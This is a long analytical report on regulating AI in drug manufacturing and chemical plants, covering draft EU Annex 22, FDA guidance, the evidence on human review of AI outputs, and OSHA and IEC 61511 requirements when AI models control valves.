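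Companies that expect frequent retraining would like to agree the procedure with regulators beforehand. IFPMA suggests using post-approval change management plans, in which a company sets out performance criteria that every updated model must meet. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of inspectors, explains that EU rules on changes to authorised medicines now give such plans a legal basis. A plan like this could save months of paperwork.

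### Other guidance on models

The FDA's closest equivalent is a draft guidance from January 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, including their manufacture. It does not divide models into permitted and excluded types. A company would instead show that a model is credible for one particular use, in seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it, called the context of use.
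3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A camera that alone decides whether a vial is sold has a lot of influence. If a laboratory also tests samples from each batch, the camera has less influence, and the company could justify testing the camera less rigorously. This approach is more flexible than the EU draft but less predictable, since two companies could reasonably disagree about how much evidence the same camera needs. The guidance was apparently still a draft in June 2026, when participants at a meeting between regulators and industry described it that way (EMA (2026)).

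The FDA's 2025 guidance on computer software assurance applies a similar approach to ordinary software. Companies identify what the software is for, consider what could go wrong if it fails, and test the riskiest functions most thoroughly. The FDA wrote the guidance mainly for medical device makers. A drug company can borrow the method but must still meet section 211.68 and Part 11.

The FDA and EMA published joint principles on good AI practice in January 2026, but these are more general and offer little help with a vial camera. IFPMA notes that they do not specifically address manufacturing. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), the two agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 terms, due in the last quarter of 2026. ISPE complained that "validation" and "test" mean different things to data scientists and GMP inspectors. The glossary could help, because a misunderstanding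 about either term could ruin an approval.

ISPE published a guide to AI in 2025 as part of GAMP, its widely used series on computerised systems. The guide gives companies a practical method for managing a model from first idea to retirement. It has no legal force, so a company that follows it still has to show an inspector that the model meets GMP.

### The dispute over adaptive models and generative AI

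Draft Annex 22 would bar three kinds of model from critical uses: those that keep learning, those that can give different outputs for the same input, and generative AI, including large language models. It allows generative AI in less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output. It doesn't mention agents, but Drapeau notes that an agent built on a language model would count as generative AI.

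The draft does not explain these exclusions, but the reason for excluding adaptive models can be inferred from the statistics. A test with 300 defects is evidence only about the version tested, so a model that changes every week would need 300 new defects every week to keep supporting a 1 percent miss rate. The exclusion would also have little effect on companies at present, since IFPMA itself reports that most manufacturing applications use locked models.

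Variable outputs are a weaker reason to exclude a model. Drug companies already validate laboratory methods whose results vary slightly, such as tests that use living cells to measure a medicine's strength. A company could run every test case ten times and count all the misses. A model whose outputs never vary can also make the same mistake every time. Engineers have already made a language model give 1,000 identical answers, yet the draft would still exclude language models by name.

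Drapeau identifies more serious problems with language models:

- The supplier may have trained the model on documents very similar to the company's test cases, and the company cannot inspect the training data to find out.
- The model can assign a high probability to a fluent sentence that is false, so a low-confidence rule will not reliably catch its errors.
- Its explanation of an answer is simply more generated text.
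- The supplier may control when the model changes.

Clause 6.1 allows a company to collect test data after training has finished. Deviation reports written last month cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year, although older reports may resemble them closely. Drapeau therefore goes a little too far in calling test independence "unprovable" for these models. The company would need new cases each time the supplier releases a new model, which is inconvenient but possible. The confidence problem is harder to solve, because the company cannot send doubtful answers to a person if the model does not reliably flag them.

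Industry groups want what is allowed to depend on the risk of each use. The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, made this case before the draft appeared. Its *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024) would take account of how much control the AI has and how far people take part in the decision. ISPE asked EMA to allow adaptive and generative models in critical uses after rigorous evaluation. It also criticised the draft's division of all uses into critical and non-critical, because official guidance on quality risk treats risk as a scale and the draft never defines "direct impact".

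The deviation tool at the packaging site illustrates the second complaint. Staff approved every rating, so the tool's effect on the product was arguably indirect. But a serious deviation with a low rating might never get a proper investigation. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether the tool was critical. If it used a language model, the answer would determine whether the company could use it at all.

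The consultation on Annex 22 ended in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet (EMA (2026)). In May, Cuddy told O'Connell that the drafting group would consider basing the rules on a model's impact instead of on whether its output varies.

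EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from three industry associations that had asked for looser rules were to give the main presentations on all six topics on the open first day. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The drafting group met in private on the second day to review what it had heard.

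EMA's questions to the experts were more sceptical. They included how guardrails (automatic limits on what a model can do or output) stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what evidence would show that they work. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* also lists the question of whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Drapeau doubts that regulators would spend two days on guardrails for a technology they had no intention of reconsidering. That is plausible, but the same questions could also lead regulators to refuse the technology and document their reasons well.

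EMA expected the workshop to lead to a report, and the annex's timetable has since slipped. In February, EMA hoped to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. Under their work plan, the inspectors are due to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, and publication is set for early 2027 according to the June minutes. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. A company that wants to use a language model for a critical decision can therefore plan only around the July 2025 exclusion, which the final text could replace with conditions that nobody outside the drafting group has seen.

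## Whether human review of AI outputs works

Draft Annex 22 would let a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. Many companies will find this attractive, because collecting 300 defects for a test can take months. This arrangement protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong. In experiments, people caught between about half and nearly all of a model's errors.

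### Less testing in exchange for human review

Clause 3.3 of the draft that PIC/S published for consultation applies when a model gives an input to a person's decision and the company has put less effort into testing the model. The description of intended use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the company must monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires the company to keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model, a person may have to check every output according to a procedure.

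The consultant Sachin Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as trading some software testing for human review. He considers the human side harder because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The draft doesn't specify how much testing a reviewer can replace or how good the reviewer has to be.

Some simple arithmetic helps here. If the model is wrong in a share m of cases, and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the share that gets through is

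m × (1 − c)

Suppose a company wants to miss no more than 1 percent of glass fragments. Without a reviewer, the model has to catch all 300 fragments in a test. If a reviewer catches half of the model's misses, the model can miss 2 percent, and catching all the fragments in a test of 150 is enough. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the misses, the model can miss 10 percent, and a test of about 30 fragments is enough.

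c can be much lower than the reviewer's general accuracy because it counts only the cases the model got wrong. A fragment that is hard for the camera to detect may also be hard for a person to detect, and the reviewer has also been shown the model's wrong answer. The company also has to test the reviewer to get evidence for c, which offsets some of the testing it saved on the model. The human clearance that the FDA demanded in its Purolea letter is likewise only as useful as the reviewer's ability to find errors.

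### An error that no single review revealed

The deviation tool that was trained on data from a sterile site and then used at a packaging site had human review from the start. According to Bhandari, who advised the company, the quality team had to approve every rating, and no single rating looked wrong to them. The problem was found in a periodic review, when someone compared a few months of results by site and saw that the packaging site's deviations were always rated medium or low.

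A reviewer who sees one deviation rated "medium" has little reason to be suspicious. Suppose that 10 percent of a site's deviations are high risk. The chance that a run contains no high-risk deviations is 35 percent for 10 deviations, 4 percent for 30, and 0.2 percent for 60. A run of 10 with no "high" rating is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but at a site with ten deviations a month, anyone who counted the ratings would have good reason to investigate after three months with no "high" rating.

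A very careful reviewer might have recognised a high-risk deviation from its description alone. Counting ratings takes less skill, but it is not part of approving individual reports, so the company has to assign it to someone. The performance monitoring in clause 10.3 of the draft would have helped only if the company had broken the results down by site.

Bhandari's story is one consultant's account of an unnamed client. He does not say how many deviations the tool rated or how many it got wrong, so the case shows how review can fail but not how often.

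Reviewers can also miss an error because they never see the case. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* describes an AI agent that reads batch records and reports only the exceptions to the quality team. The agent compares a result with a limit that is current and approved, but for the wrong strength of the product. The result falls within that limit, so the agent reports nothing and the quality team approves the record. To catch the error, the company would have to check a sample of the records that the agent cleared.

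Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarizes the psychological research, describes two kinds of error that can result: errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may make reviewers more careful, but they still need a way to identify which outputs are wrong.

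### Experiments in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied 92 people in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the rest were staff familiar with the process. None of the results therefore come from working plant operators. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23 with increasing levels of support:

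1. Unsorted alarms and paper procedures.
2. Alarms sorted by priority and paper procedures.
3. Sorted alarms and procedures on a screen.
4. The same as group 3, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover.

Everyone faced three faults. In the first two, the pressure control or nitrogen supply of a methanol tank failed. In the third, the reactor was at risk of overheating and the operator had to deal with a flood of alarms.

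In the two tank scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The rate of failed outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the three scenarios, but each group had 21 people in the final analysis, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

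Sorting the alarms may have helped more in the difficult scenario, where the second group had a significantly lower error rate than the first. But the researchers made nearly 100 comparisons between groups, so several would look significant by chance, and this result was not especially strong.

An earlier paper on the experiment, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues published in 2024, reports that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Others tried to follow both the procedures and the AI's suggestions, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI.

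Participants were also supposed to click a button to accept each suggestion, and they frequently forgot. A plant that used those clicks as its record of human decisions would often not know who had followed the AI's advice. The participants had one hour of training, so experienced operators might do better.

The experiment measured whether AI advice helped people control the plant, not how often they caught wrong advice, so it provides no estimate of c.

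### Experiments in visual inspection

The best evidence on plant staff comes from an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited the entire available workforce of one shift, 48 people. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to inspect 200 product images for defects such as missing components. All the workers saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map showing where the model had flagged possible defects.

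The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. "Balanced accuracy" in the table is the average of the share of defective items (or diseased lungs) that people identified and the share of good items (or healthy lungs) they passed.

| | Person with score only | Person with score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
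| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: wrong AI verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. Those with heat maps overruled almost all of the AI's errors but did only slightly better than it on average, because people also overrule the AI when it is right. Workers with only a score did this in 6.5 percent of cases, and workers with heat maps in 1.4 percent.

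These small percentages matter a lot when a model is usually right. Suppose a model judges 1,000 items and gets 10 wrong. At the rates from the Siemens experiment, a worker with only a score would correct about 9 of the 10 errors but introduce 64 new ones. A worker with heat maps would correct nearly all 10 and introduce 14. Many of the new errors may be rejections of good products, which cost money but harm nobody. If the worker also passes defective products that the model had rejected, the review has made the product less safe.

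The radiologists found many more lesions than the AI did, which is a strong argument for keeping them. But they overruled only about half of its wrong verdicts, and the heat maps did not improve this. *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible explanation from earlier research, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A missing component on a circuit board is easy to see once a heat map points to the empty space, but a faint shadow on a lung is still hard to judge after someone has pointed it out. A glass fragment in a vial could be easy or hard to judge, depending on its size and position, so a drug company can't assume it will get the Siemens result.

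The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the score improved or worsened the workers' performance. It lasted only 35 minutes, while a reviewer on a real line would do the job for months and see very few serious errors. Andy Greenberg, a consultant interviewed by O'Connell, calls complacency a predictable response to a tool that is usually right, because people put less effort into each check after seeing enough correct answers.

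### Experiments with text and data

Drug companies are more likely to start with AI-written reports than with AI inspection, but the evidence on human review of such reports comes from a less similar setting. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 members of the US public to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control which were wrong. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

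These participants accepted more wrong figures, apparently because agreeing with the AI was less work. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

Review in a drug company can create the same incentive. Approving a deviation report may take a password and a click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation, waiting for a new draft and perhaps delaying a batch. A company could make the difference in effort smaller by asking reviewers to note which source records they checked before they approve a report. It could also let them pass a doubtful report to a colleague without writing the correction themselves.

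Another promising method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. At the packaging site, the reviewer could have read each incident description and chosen a risk level before seeing the tool's rating. She would probably have rated some deviations as high risk and immediately seen that the tool's ratings differed. This method takes more time, and it works better for ratings than for long documents because few people would want to write a whole report before reading the AI's draft.

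No method is certain to work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI they knew was usually right, and concludes that it is not straightforward to help them meaningfully. Quality staff have more expertise than the public and more reason to be careful, so they may do better than Beck's participants. A company would have to measure how well its own staff review AI output.

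### The reviewer's workload

Suppose the vial line sends 0.5 percent of its 144,000 vials per shift to a person. At 20 seconds each, these 720 vials take four hours, so one employee can review them and still have time for breaks and other work.

The workload is highest when the line has a problem. If a dirty lens doubles the number of cases, the reviewer needs the full eight hours. If the number triples, she has only 13 seconds for each case. She is then under the most pressure to hurry when her judgment matters most. The company should decide in advance at what number of cases it will stop the line.

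Clause 10.5 might require human review of every output, which is impossible here on any reasonable budget. At the Siemens workers' pace of about five seconds per item, checking 144,000 vials would take 200 hours, or 25 people working a full eight-hour shift without a break. A company can't realistically use human review to justify less testing of a model that runs at this speed, unless people review only the cases where the model's confidence is low and the company tests the model fully for the rest.

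The effect of review also depends on which vials the reviewer sees. If the 720 cases are all vials that the model rejected, she can recover good vials but cannot find defective ones that the model passed. She can also return defective vials to the batch by mistake. If 140 of the 720 are defective and she wrongly passes 1 percent of them, one or two defective vials will reach patients each shift, about as many as the model missed by itself in the earlier example.

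Vials with scores close to the limit are a better use of her time. The draft suggests letting a model return "undecided", which would send these vials to a person, but a person would still not see the vials that the model passes with high confidence.

Reading time limits how many documents a person can review. A quality manager who needs 15 minutes to check a deviation report against its sources can review about 30 in a full working day. If AI lets her colleagues write 60 a day, she will either fall behind or spend less than the 15 minutes she needs on each.

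### Measuring the reviewer

Clause 3.3 would require companies to monitor the reviewer's performance but doesn't specify how. Four measures are practical, and each can mislead.

Seeded errors are the most direct way to estimate c, the share of the model's errors that a reviewer catches. The company puts known mistakes into the reviewer's normal work, such as a stored image of a cracked vial that the model appears to have passed, and counts how many she catches. The system has to label these cases as tests, hidden from the reviewer, so that they never enter a batch record. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

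Seeded errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. If they appear too often, reviewers may become more alert than usual. The company can seed only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The deviation tool's owners would have learned nothing about the packaging site from a test with misspelled batch numbers and missing dates.

In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. This can reveal errors that nobody planted. Suppose two people check the same 500 reports. The first finds 18 genuine errors, and the second finds 15, of which the first had caught 12, or 80 percent. If the first reviewer caught the same share of all errors, there were about 18 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5 in total. Together they found 21, so one or two probably remain.

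This estimate is too optimistic if both people miss the same difficult cases, and even less reliable if both have seen the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same AI suggestions have influenced them all.

Override rates are much easier to collect, because the system already records when a person changes the AI's output. But a low rate is ambiguous. Brice Dreamer, Greenberg's colleague, told O'Connell that a correction rate of zero might mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. A rate of zero could also be due to chance. If a tool is wrong in 1 percent of reports and a reviewer catches 90 percent of its errors, she still has a 16 percent chance of correcting nothing in 200 reports.

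High override rates aren't necessarily good either. The Siemens workers who saw only a score overruled correct verdicts more often and got worse results. A manager who sets a target for overrides will probably get many pointless edits.

Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too fast to be thorough. Nobody can check a ten-page report in eight seconds, for example, and a sudden drop in review time is a reason to talk to the reviewer. A normal review time is weak evidence that the reviewer was careful. At Siemens, workers with and without heat maps both spent about five seconds on each image, but the median error rate was five times higher without heat maps. A long review time may only mean that the reviewer left the report open while doing something else.

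Control rooms can use similar data. Amazu and colleagues took reaction times, alarm acknowledgements and the number of displays opened from the simulator's logs. They point out that real plants also store records of operators' actions but rarely analyse them. Someone has to interpret these figures too, because an operator who acknowledges many alarms may be working hard or may not know which one matters.

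A sensible company would combine a few of these measures. It can track override rates and review times continuously, seed errors every month, and run a blind second review of a small sample. If reviewers catch 50 percent of errors when the company had assumed 90 percent, it needs to test the model more thoroughly or change how people review the outputs.

### When to remove the reviewer

Since workers given only a score did worse than the AI alone, a company could reasonably ask whether it needs a reviewer for every decision. People are also too slow for some tasks, such as the constant valve adjustments at ENEOS that Control Global describes. A reviewer who approves everything may be worse than none, because managers and inspectors will believe somebody is checking. She may also take the blame for errors she could not realistically have caught.

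The main argument for keeping people involved is that they can notice things the model's developers did not test for. The radiologists found 90 percent of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71 percent. Senoner and colleagues also note that dust or a change in lighting can cause errors even in a model that normally performs well. Removing people from routine work is also risky. Amazu and colleagues warn that operators who only monitor for long periods can lose track of the process, and then suddenly have to take over when the automation fails. But a reviewer who routinely approves outputs without looking at them will lose track of it too.

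People who no longer make individual decisions can still oversee the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between people who approve each decision ("in the loop"), people who monitor the system and handle exceptions ("on the loop"), and people who set its objectives and review its overall performance ("over the loop"). An over-the-loop review uncovered the packaging-site error after reviews of individual cases had missed it.

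A company has the strongest case for removing the human reviewer when it can test the model against known answers and independent safeguards limit the harm from a mistake. A camera that inspects vials can meet the first condition because the company can run vials with known defects past it every day. Deviation ratings are harder to test because experts may disagree about the right answer, and a wrong rating can go unnoticed for months. A person should keep assigning these ratings, preferably before seeing the AI's suggestion, and someone else should compare the results across sites.

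Under the draft annex, a company that removes the reviewer also loses its reason for testing the model less.

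## AI control in chemical plants: authorisation, safety layers and incident records

The employer at a chemical plant has to show that a competent team analysed the hazards, that somebody authorised each change before anyone made it, and that the devices meant to prevent an accident work. The employer has the same duties when an AI model moves the valves. Chemical plants have no equivalent of the batch certificate, and no Qualified Person or quality unit approves their daily operation.

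### What OSHA requires

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the US process safety standard in section 1910.119 of its rules, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR). The standard covers processes that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas in one place. A US column that purified butadiene, like the one at ENEOS Materials, would fall under the standard once its process held that much flammable gas.

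The employer starts with a hazard analysis. The team doing it needs expertise in engineering and operations, and must include someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The analysis must cover what happens if the controls fail. A team must update it at least every five years, and the employer keeps every version for the life of the process.

Many teams use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they go through the plant piece by piece and apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. In the slides *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) suggests adding guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works for the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but the slides do not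 represent HSE policy, and their worked example is a driverless factory vehicle. The words transfer fairly easily to a column. Under "misinterpretation", the team could ask what the model would do if a level sensor stuck at 50 percent while the column kept filling.

The standard does not require anyone on the team to understand AI, and the person who does may work for the supplier. Paragraph (p) helps a little by requiring the employer to give the team all the information it needs, including trade secrets, though the employer may ask members to sign a confidentiality agreement. But this duty falls on the employer, so the purchase contract has to oblige the supplier to provide the information.

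Written operating procedures must cover every phase from start-up to emergency shutdown, state the operating limits and explain how to correct a deviation. The employer must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators and certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. An advisory appendix recommends describing the logic of any software that controls the process, because operators may not be able to see that logic for themselves. A plant cannot write out the logic of a reinforcement-learning model as a list of steps, but it can tell operators which readings the model uses, which valves it moves and how far, what its designers trained it to maximise, and when to switch it off.

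If an incident caused or could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, the employer must begin an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. The employer must also certify at least every three years that it has checked its compliance.

The standard requires names in only a few records, such as those of equipment tests and training. The employer's procedure for changes must address "authorization requirements", but the employer decides who can authorise a change. An inspector would therefore start with that procedure. An employer could easily make the mistake of treating a new AI model as an IT project, which an IT manager approves without anyone from process safety seeing it.

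### Authorising a model to move valves

Suppose a US plant wants to copy ENEOS and let a model move two valves that operators have so far adjusted by hand. Paragraph (l), on management of change, lists five points that the plant's procedure must address before the change:

| Point in the standard | What the plant could put on file |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Simulator tests, and a log of the model's advice compared with what operators did |
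| Effect on safety and health | Analysis of what happens if the model opens both valves fully, closes them or stops responding |
| Changes to operating procedures | Instructions for switching the model off and running the column by hand |
| Time period | A trial with an end date, after which operators take the valves back unless someone approves an extension |
| Authorisation | Signature of the production manager, after review by process, control and safety engineers |

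The plant must also train the affected operators and maintenance staff before starting up with the change. When a trial is going well, its end date is easy to neglect. OSHA's appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and the temporary pipe at Flixborough was one such change.

### Whether a retrained model is a "replacement in kind"

Management of change does not apply to a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A plant can therefore replace a failed pump with another that meets the same specification without reviewing the change. A company that retrains its model every month would like to treat each new version as a replacement in kind.

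The company has a reasonable argument if its specification describes performance. For example, the specification might require the model to keep the column's level between 40 and 60 percent, move each valve by no more than 2 percent a minute and pass 500 simulated disturbances. A retrained model that does all this satisfies the specification, just as a pump from a different manufacturer can satisfy a pump specification.

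This argument is weak because a pump's specification covers nearly everything that matters for safety, whereas 500 simulations cover only a small part of what a model might do. The new version could pass all of them and still behave differently from the old one in untested conditions. The company also presumably retrained the model because it wanted different behaviour. OSHA's appendix lists "computer program revisions" among its examples of equipment changes, along with changes to alarms and interlocks. The appendix is not binding, but an employer that ignored it would struggle to explain why a revised model needed less attention than a revised program.

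A retrained model is therefore best treated as a change. The exemption still covers some routine work:

| Event | Replacement in kind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same model file on an identical new server | Yes | The hash shows that nothing in the model has changed |
| Model retrained on recent data | No | It may respond differently to the same readings |
| Same model with wider valve limits | No | It can now do things that nobody analysed |
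| Same model moves from giving advice to controlling valves | No | Procedures and the operator's job change |
| Same model, but a new heat exchanger in the plant | No, if the exchanger's specification differs | The plant no longer matches the simulator |

Adaptive models are harder to fit into the procedure because it must address the five points "prior to any change", and these models change while running. The appendix accepts that operators need flexibility within the established limits. This covers a model's valve movements, which are ordinary operation, but is less convincing for changes to the model itself. When an operator learns a new task, the employer has to record the training and how it verified that the person understood it. A model that updates itself overnight has gone through no such check, which weakens the argument a supplier could make that operators also learn on the job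 without a change review each time they improve.

A plant could avoid a lengthy review for every retraining by approving a standard test and a short review form in advance, as long as a named person still checks the results and authorises each version. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET, 2024), recommends version control for data, algorithms, third-party code and AI tools as well as hardware and software. Without those records, the reviewer cannot tell what differs between two versions.

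### EPA, Seveso and COMAH

OSHA's standard protects workers, and a parallel Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule protects people outside the plant. EU and British rules cover both groups.

| Rules | Main evidence | Who receives it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standard | Hazard analyses, procedures, change and audit records | The employer keeps it for inspectors | In force |
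| EPA Risk Management Program | Similar records, plus a risk management plan | The plan goes to EPA | In force; EPA has proposed looser requirements |
| Seveso III (EU) and COMAH (Britain) | Prevention policy, and a safety report at sites with the largest quantities | The report goes to the authorities | In force |

EPA's management-of-change clause, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces, lists the same five points and has the same exemption as OSHA's. A plant covered by both rules can therefore use one review for a retrained model.

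Other parts of EPA's programme have changed repeatedly. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes a 2017 rule whose main provisions the government paused, a 2019 rule that withdrew or modified many of them, and a 2024 rule that restored and expanded many. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting back the 2024 rule on topics including third-party audits, employee participation and the documentation of recommendations that a company declines. On 7 August the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA proposes significant revisions to risk management program regulations* (2026), expected a final rule later in the year and described the aim as closer alignment with OSHA. Since EPA's and OSHA's clauses on change already match, the duty to review a new model would probably survive. A company should still check the final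 text before dropping any audit.

Under Seveso III and COMAH, the operator of a site with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must show in its safety report that it has identified the major hazards and taken the necessary measures. It must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if a modification could significantly affect those hazards. In Britain, HSE guidance for these sites lists the usual functions of control and protection systems, including preventing automatic or manual control actions that might start a hazardous event. For an AI controller, this means a separate check that blocks a dangerous valve command however the model produced it.

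### Who stayed in charge at ENEOS

ENEOS followed much of this pattern with its distillation column. It chose not to use AI for tasks that conventional controllers already handled well. The first closed-loop run ended on 21 February 2022, after 35 days. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa reported stable control for almost a year while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C and the feed composition changed from day to day.

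Operators could switch off the AI model, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remained active. According to Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The published accounts do not include the name of the person who authorised the move to closed-loop control or what that person reviewed.

The fallback to manual control also deserves more attention. If operators switch the model off, they have to go back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, some operators may never have done this on the real column. OSHA's standard would require refresher training at least every three years. This training should include manual control of the column, preferably on the simulator that engineers built to train the model.

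Holding every valve still when the AI fails can be unsafe. In a well-known incident at a computer-controlled batch reactor, the designers had specified that after any fault the computer should leave all settings as they were and sound an alarm. A minor gearbox fault occurred just after the reactor had received its catalyst, when the computer was starting to increase the cooling. The computer left the settings unchanged, as specified, so the cooling stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve.

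ENEOS could keep the same model after modifying the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa presents this as a strength, and it may well be one, but a model trained on a simulator of the old plant is less well tested for the modified plant, even though the model itself is unchanged. Under US rules, the modification would need its own change review unless it was a replacement in kind, and the reviewers should check whether the simulator still matches the plant.

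Yokogawa has sold the technology as a service since February 2023. In a newer use, at the Aramco gas facility, several control agents work at once. A hazard analysis there has to cover the agents together, because an agent that saves steam in its own unit may disturb the feed to the next unit. In Britain, Chambers and a colleague reported in 2025 that HSE researchers had collected 247 examples of AI use in 14 sectors from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. Because of how they were collected, the examples illustrate the variety of uses but can't be used to estimate how common closed-loop control is.

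### Safety layers

Process engineers assume that any controller will eventually fail, so they put several independent layers of protection between a failure and an accident. If a controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise, an alarm should prompt an operator to correct it. If the operator does not act in time and the pressure passes a set limit, a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a safe state. A relief valve and a containment wall may provide further protection.

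IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in the process industries. The current edition of its main part dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's catalogue (IEC, 2026). Engineers keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault that creates a danger cannot also disable the protection against it. If both used the same pressure sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would let the pressure rise and the safety system would not respond.

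Layer of protection analysis, which IEC describes in an advisory annex to the standard, puts numbers on this. The expected frequency of the accident is

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where f₀ is how often the initial failure happens each year, and each p is the chance that one layer fails when the plant needs it. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in ten years, the alarm and operator fail 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 200:

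| | Separate alarm | AI also manages the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous controller failures | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Alarm and operator fail | 1 in 10 | Not counted |
| Safety instrumented system fails | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected accidents | 0.00005 a year | 0.0005 a year |
| Average interval | 20,000 years | 2,000 years |

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. An AI system that misreads the pressure might both leave the wrong valve open and suppress the alarm as a nuisance. The analyst then cannot count the alarm as a layer. If the alarm was assumed to fail one time in ten, the expected accident frequency is ten times higher without it.

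A supplier might object that the alarm would still work in many cases. If a share d of the AI's dangerous failures also disables the alarm, the chance that the alarm layer fails is

d + (1 − d) × 0.1

With d at 10 percent, this comes to 0.19, and accidents are nearly twice as frequent as with a separate alarm. At 50 percent, they are 5.5 times as frequent. The objection is fair in principle, but nobody has a reliable value of d for a new model, so it is safer to give the layer no credit.

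To get back to one accident in 20,000 years, the company would need a safety system that fails 1 time in 2,000. Under the standard, that means moving from safety integrity level 2 to level 3, which requires more equipment and testing. Leaving the alarm on a separate system is much cheaper. At a large European site, a tenfold increase would also be a strong reason to review the safety report.

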